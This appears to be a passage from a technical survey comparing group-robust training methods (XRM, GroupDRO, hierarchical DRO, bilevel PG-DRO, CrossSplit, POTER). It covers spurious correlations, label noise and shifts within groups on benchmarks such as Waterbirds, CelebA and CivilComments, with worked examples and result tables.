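The benefit was smaller on Waterbirds. With a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.0% for REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, and from 73.0% to 75.0% for CORAL. GroupDRO stayed at 78.0%. With a ResNet-50, adaptive GroupDRO reached 87.8%, which Matymov and colleagues compare with 86.0% for ordinary GroupDRO. They took the 86.0% from Sagawa and colleagues, whose best result was 91.4%. On PACS, adaptive GroupDRO averaged 85.25%, about the same as ERM in the original DomainBed study.

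Matymov and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for test environments that differ from the policy. If the KL divergence from the policy to the test distribution over γ is at most ρ, the shift adds at most √(ρ/2) to a loss between 0 and 1. For a divergence of 0.02, the limit is 0.1, but for 0.5 it is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful for a two-class problem. The bound covers only changes that the chosen transformations can produce.

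UAED therefore needs more prior knowledge than XRM. Someone has to choose the transformations, and they can only vary the link between colour and label if they know that colour might be spurious. The Waterbirds experiments also used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. UAED may work well for a developer who can safely recolour digits or replace backgrounds, but it does not help find a spurious attribute that nobody has suspected.

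## Label noise, shifts within groups and several spurious attributes

In the standard benchmarks, the main difference between training and test data is the proportions of the groups. A blond man in CelebA's test set, for example, looks much like a blond man in its training set. In practice, the examples within a group can also change, labels can be wrong, and the data may contain several shortcuts that a network could learn. These conditions cause problems with human group labels as well as inferred ones, and much of the harm occurs in the second stage, group-robust training.

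### Hierarchical DRO

GroupDRO protects against every mixture of the training groups, but not against changes inside a group. Jo and colleagues argue that such changes mostly threaten small groups, because a few training images cannot represent all the variety in a group. Their method, hierarchical DRO, therefore allows two kinds of change at once. The groups can have any proportions, as in GroupDRO, and each example can also move a limited distance while keeping its label. They measure this distance between features in the network's last hidden layer. The objective is

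min over θ of max over q of the sum of q_g × A_g(θ)

For each example in group g, the method finds the highest loss that the last layer gives anywhere within a distance ε_g of the example's features, and A_g is the average of these losses. If every ε_g is zero, the method is the same as GroupDRO. Jo and colleagues set ε_g to ε/√n_g, so that smaller groups get more protection. On Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is 7.9 times the radius for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

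They chose to move the examples because the common alternative, a limit on KL divergence, only allows reweighting the existing ones. For example, if no blond man in the training set wears glasses, reweighting can't produce one.

Training adds one step to the GroupDRO algorithm. After drawing an example, it moves the features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they have moved further than ε_g. It then uses the loss at the resulting features to update the group weights and the network.

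For two classes and a linear last layer with weights w, Shen and colleagues derive the worst move exactly. If the output favours the correct label by m, moving the features directly against w lowers m by ε_g × ‖w‖, and no other allowed move lowers it more. The logistic loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−m + ε_g × ‖w‖))

With m = 2, ε_g = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 2, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. Sagawa and colleagues' group-size adjustment adds a constant to each group's loss, but this increase depends on w, so the network can reduce it during training.

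Jo and colleagues tested the method on three altered datasets, changing one group in each:

- **CMNIST** is a version of ColorMNIST whose groups combine label and colour. The red digits with label 1 are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees at test time.
- **Waterbirds** has only waterfowl among the training waterbirds on land, and only seabirds among the test ones.
- **CelebA** has no glasses on the blond men in training, and glasses on all of them at test time.

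The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. All five methods use known groups. LISA is a form of Mixup. DFR here retrains the last layer on training images. PDE starts with a small group-balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data.

| Method | CMNIST, original | CMNIST, altered | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, altered | CelebA, original | CelebA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
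| GroupDRO | 73.1 | 65.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| DFR | 59.8 | 28.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 | 65.3 | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 73.6 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

On CelebA, GroupDRO loses 29.5 points. Hierarchical DRO loses 18.3, so it is only a partial remedy.

Waterbirds appears to get easier for GroupDRO after the shift. Jo and colleagues trace this to wrong labels in the original dataset, where three landbird species are labeled "waterbird". With those labels corrected, GroupDRO scores 94.1% on the original data, so the shift does lower its accuracy. The correction alone adds 3.5 points, more than the gap between many of the methods tested on this dataset.

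On the original CMNIST, GroupDRO reaches 73.1% when its groups use the true colours. Pezeshki and colleagues report 69.7% with XRM's groups on their version of the dataset.

The altered CelebA contains a new shortcut as well as a shift within one group. The other groups keep their glasses, so no man with glasses in the training set is blond. A network can learn to classify men with glasses as not blond, which gives the wrong answer for every blond man in the test set. GroupDRO cannot correct this by reweighting, because the training set has no blond men with glasses to upweight.

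### XRM on the altered datasets

Shen and colleagues ran XRM and several other inference methods under similar conditions. They used the same altered CelebA but left out Waterbirds, partly because of its annotation errors and small size. For CMNIST, they rotated the validation digits as well as the test digits, because tuning on upright digits had made results vary by 8 to 10 points between runs.

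They also altered CivilComments, changing only the toxic comments that mention black people. None of these comments also mentions white people in the training set, but all of them do in the test set.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last method of each kind is Shen and colleagues' own.

| Method | Groups | CMNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
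| ERM | None | 1.6 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| AGRO | Inferred | 22.8 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| GIC | Inferred | 25.7 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | Inferred | 68.8 | 51.4 | 25.9 |
| SSA | Inferred | 70.0 | 58.6 | 27.4 |
| PG-DRO | Inferred | 64.3 | 66.7 | 16.1 |
| Bilevel PG-DRO | Inferred | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.2 |
| GroupDRO | Known | 71.3 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Hierarchical DRO | Known | 72.7 | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| Bilevel hierarchical DRO | Known | 74.2 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

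XRM trails GroupDRO with known groups by 2.5 points on CMNIST, 7.8 on CelebA and 8.9 on CivilComments. Compared with Pezeshki and colleagues' results on the ordinary CelebA, accuracy is about 38 points lower for XRM and about 29 points lower for GroupDRO with known groups. The two papers ran different experiments, but roughly three quarters of XRM's drop also occurs when the groups are known.

XRM's first stage is unlikely to do worse here, because the altered training set has 1,461 blond men instead of 1,387 and the glasses appear only in the test set. Most of the drop in performance must come from training on groups that do not represent the test data.

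On CivilComments, XRM, SSA, PG-DRO and known-group GroupDRO score below ERM and far below the 50% that guessing would give. A new shortcut probably explains this too. Shen and colleagues moved 1,278 toxic comments that mention both black and white people out of the training set. Among the remaining comments that mention black people, a mention of white people now indicates a harmless comment. It is unclear why GIC's groups give much better results than the known groups.

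XRM's exact scores are less certain than this pattern. Shen and colleagues tried three combinations of settings for XRM's first stage, compared with ten in the original paper. The altered CelebA test set has only 116 blond men, so XRM's 7.8-point deficit to GroupDRO amounts to about nine images if blond men are the worst group. Scores also vary between implementations. On the same altered CelebA, PDE scored 56.3% in Jo and colleagues' experiments and 35.9% in Shen and colleagues', while DFR scored 50.3% and 65.5%, respectively. The two papers agree closely on GroupDRO and hierarchical DRO.

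### Learning the groups from validation performance

Bilevel PG-DRO extends PG-DRO, which gives each example a probability of belonging to each group. It solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains the last layer W on the inferred groups:

min over W of max over q of [ sum of q_g × L_g(W) − (η/2) × ‖q − 1/G‖² + (λ/2) × ‖W‖² ]

G is the number of groups, and the term with η keeps the group weights close to equal. For two groups with losses of 0.20 and 1.40, the weights differ by 1.20/η. They are 0.44 and 0.56 with η = 10, and 0.20 and 0.80 with η = 2. With η = 1.2 or less, the second group gets all the weight.

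The outer problem adjusts η, the group predictor and the rest of the network to lower the worst-group loss on validation data, with the penalty on unrealistic group proportions mentioned earlier.

Because solving the inner problem completely before every outer step would take too long, Shen and colleagues adjust all the variables together. They add to the outer objective a large multiple of a gap that measures how far W and q are from solving the inner problem. The gap is the highest value that any q could give the inner objective for the current W, minus the lowest value that any W could give it for the current q. It is zero only at a solution.

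On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain over PG-DRO comes from the bilevel set-up. With η fixed at 1 and no penalty on group proportions, it reaches 66.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 16.1% for PG-DRO. Learning η adds only 0.2 points on CivilComments, 0.7 on CMNIST and 3.4 on CelebA.

Bilevel PG-DRO is not a substitute for XRM, because it needs group labels. Shen and colleagues sampled 5% of the validation data for CMNIST, 15% for CelebA and 3% for CivilComments, then divided each sample between the group predictor and the outer problem. The CelebA sample would contain only about 26 blond men. But bilevel PG-DRO trains most of the network on the labelled examples, while SSA and PG-DRO use them only to train an attribute predictor and choose settings.

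The validation data also show the shift on two of the three datasets. In CMNIST, the validation digits in the affected group have the same rotation as the test digits. Every rotated digit has label 1, so the rotation alone identifies the label. In CivilComments, the validation set keeps its original mixture. Probably about 41% of its toxic comments that mention black people also mention white people, as in the original training and test sets.

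CelebA is the fairest test because only its validation set contains no blond men with glasses. Bilevel PG-DRO leads PG-DRO there by 10 points, a much smaller margin than on CivilComments but still a substantial one.

Moving features, as Hierarchical DRO does, did not help when the groups were inferred. When Shen and colleagues added this step to bilevel PG-DRO with learned radii, every radius shrank to zero on CMNIST. Fixed radii lowered accuracy. With known groups, learning the radii raised accuracy on CelebA from 77.0% to 82.8% but made little difference on the other two datasets.

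### When a confident mistake means a wrong label

XRM treats a confident held-out mistake as evidence that an example belongs to the minority. The mistake could also mean that the label is wrong. Kim, Baratin and colleagues (2022), in *CrossSplit*, use almost the same design as XRM to find and correct wrong labels:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves, and assign one network to each. Both networks first train briefly on all the data.
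2. Train each network on its own half, replacing each label with a mixture of the given label and the other network's prediction.
3. Also train each network on the other half's images without their labels, since each network otherwise learns from only half of the data.

The label in the second step is

β × (the other network's prediction) + (1 − β) × (the given label)

The weight β is larger when the prediction differs more from the given label, relative to other examples of the same class. Suppose an image has the label "waterbird", the other network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95, and β is 0.9. The new label is then 85.5% landbird and 14.5% waterbird.

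Like CrossSplit, XRM moves labels towards the other network's prediction. CrossSplit keeps the networks trained on the changed labels, whereas XRM discards its two classifiers, restores the original labels and puts the disputed examples in their own groups, which GroupDRO can then emphasise. If an image labelled as a waterbird actually shows a landbird, CrossSplit corrects an error that XRM will emphasise. If the image does show a waterbird, but on land, CrossSplit moves a correct label towards the wrong class on one of the most useful images in the dataset.

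Kim and colleagues note that mislabelled examples are notoriously hard to tell from difficult ones. CrossSplit corrects labels gradually instead of making a firm decision about which are wrong, but it still treats disagreement as a sign of error.

Wrong labels could quickly contaminate XRM's groups on Waterbirds. Suppose a random share of the training labels is wrong and both XRM classifiers follow the background perfectly. XRM then puts mislabelled majority images in the second environment, because they count as mistakes, and mislabelled minority images in the first, because their wrong labels match their backgrounds.

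| Wrong labels | Correctly labelled minority images in the second environment | Mislabelled majority images in the second environment | Share correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 238 | 46 | 84% |
| 10% | 216 | 456 | 32% |
| 30% | 168 | 1,367 | 11% |

Label noise affects the most important group, waterbirds on land, even more. With 10% of labels wrong, the inferred group "waterbirds in the second environment" contains about 50 waterbirds on land and 350 landbirds on land mislabeled as waterbirds. GroupDRO would train the model to classify all 400 as waterbirds.

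Knowing every image's background would not prevent this, because the group with the background "land" and the noisy label "waterbird" contains the same 400 images.

Wrong labels also make it harder to choose XRM's settings by counting flips. Without label noise, classifiers that follow the background flip 240 labels, and those that follow the bird's shape flip none. With 30% noise, the counts are about 1,535 and 1,439, so the flip count hardly distinguishes the two kinds of classifier.

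### Why XRM still works on ColorMNIST

A quarter of the labels in ColorMNIST disagree with the digit's shape, yet XRM with GroupDRO comes close to the best possible accuracy there. This is because the labels were first derived from the shape, a quarter of them were then changed, and the colours were chosen last, based on the resulting labels. A digit with a wrong label is therefore as likely as any other to have the colour that matches its label.

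If XRM's classifiers rely on colour, the second environment contains the digits whose colour disagrees with the label. About 25% of the labels are wrong in each environment, so shape is equally reliable in both. Training with GroupDRO should therefore produce a classifier that relies on shape.

The result would be very different if the makers had coloured the digits before changing the labels. In the table, colour is assumed to match the original label for 85% of the digits in both cases.

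| Order of generation | Shape agrees with the label, first environment | Shape agrees with the label, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed, then colours chosen | 75% | 75% |
| Colours chosen, then labels changed | 94% | 35% |

In the second case, wrong labels cause most of the disagreements between colour and label. Shape would therefore look unreliable, and XRM with GroupDRO would probably fail.

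Waterbirds also has the safer kind of noise, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds to match the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones. So neither benchmark shows how XRM performs when label errors are introduced after the image is made. For real photographs, the effect depends on why annotators make mistakes. Random mistakes would contaminate the second environment. If annotators call a landbird a waterbird because they see water, the wrong label matches the background and the image goes to the first environment.

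### POTER: weighting examples without using their losses

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose a method called POTER that does not use a classifier's mistakes at all. Three of its four designers also developed hierarchical DRO. POTER compares the training images with a small reference set:

1. Build the reference set from validation images with correct labels and known groups, giving most or all of the weight to minority groups. On Waterbirds, it contains only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
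2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training images' total weight onto the reference images. Moving weight between two images costs the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network.
3. For each training image i, compute f_i, which measures how much the total cost would change if that image had slightly more weight.
4. Give the image a training weight proportional to exp(−f_i / τ), and train a classifier once on the weighted average loss.

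The constant τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ = 1, an image whose f_i is 2 lower than another's gets about 7.4 times as much weight.

For images labelled "waterbird", the reference images are waterbirds on land. A typical waterbird on water is far from them because of its background, and a mislabelled landbird is far from them because of the bird itself, so both get little weight. A loss-based method would instead give the mislabelled landbird a large weight.

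The next table shows worst-group accuracy (%) after Jo and colleagues changed a randomly chosen share of the training labels. KNN-RAD is an earlier method that corrects labels using similar examples and then retrains the last layer.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO, known groups | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
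| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO, known groups | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

GroupDRO loses about 18 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA when a tenth of the labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues point out that SSA and GIC use GroupDRO and probably share this weakness. The same reasoning applies to XRM, which is not in the comparison.

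In another test, only the minority groups had wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's accuracy dropped by about 81 points on Waterbirds, to 7.5%, and by about 16 points on CelebA, to 63.7%. At 60%, POTER's accuracy was still 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

XRM might handle this kind of noise better than random noise across the whole dataset. If its classifiers rely on the background, XRM puts the mislabelled minority images in the first environment, which leaves the second one clean. With 60% noise on Waterbirds, though, the second environment would shrink from 240 images to 96, including only about 22 waterbirds on land.

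POTER's advantage depends on its validation set, which has correct labels as well as group labels. Anyone with such data could retrain the last layer on it, as Kirichenko and colleagues do in DFR. The noise experiments do not include that version of DFR, so they do not show whether POTER makes the best use of the clean examples.

### Several spurious attributes

The glasses in CelebA are a second attribute, which the usual groups don't include. Each new attribute with two values doubles the number of groups, so recording every relevant attribute may not solve this. The table assumes a dataset the size of Waterbirds, in which each spurious attribute agrees with the label in 95% of images, independently of the others.

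| Spurious attributes | Groups | Images in which all of them disagree with the label | Waterbirds among those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 240 | 56 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

With two attributes, GroupDRO would have to estimate one group's loss from about three images, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave about 24 images in total. Bender and colleagues call this a main weakness of DFR and related methods. Their approach adds examples to the rare groups by creating altered images. The problem is worse when data are scarce, as in the experiments of Delzer and Bender.

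XRM avoids tiny groups because it always infers two environments, but a two-way split can fail to reveal a spurious attribute. In the earlier example with a background and a weaker watermark, the split revealed the background but left the watermark equally reliable in both environments.

A two-way split works better when the attributes are equally strong. Suppose three independent attributes each agree with the label in 80% of images, and the first classifier follows the majority of the three. The second environment contains the 10.4% of images in which at least two attributes disagree with the label. Each attribute agrees with the label in 86% of the first environment and 31% of the second, so the split exposes all three.

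Even then, reweighting the two environments cannot remove all the information the attributes carry about the label. In the original data, images in which all three attributes agree with the label are 64 times as common as images in which none does. Images in which exactly two agree are only four times as common as images in which exactly one does. A single change in the balance between the environments cannot bring both ratios to one.

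Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. An earlier paper, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, is named after this problem. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) also describes it and lists the interaction of several shortcuts as an open problem for language models. It adds that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown, which is the situation XRM addresses.

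Running XRM again on the same data would not solve this, because the new classifiers would learn the background again. A second run would need data reweighted to make the background uninformative, so that the watermark became the strongest shortcut. The two runs together could then separate both attributes, but the resulting groups would be as small as those made from human labels. In the watermark example, both attributes disagree with the label in only 1% of images.

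In medical images, several attributes may change together. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that large pretrained pathology models encode differences in scanners and in how laboratories prepare samples. If each hospital has its own scanner and staining method, one split that separates hospitals could expose both attributes. But the attributes vary separately when hospitals share scanners and stain samples differently, and a two-way split could again miss the weaker one.
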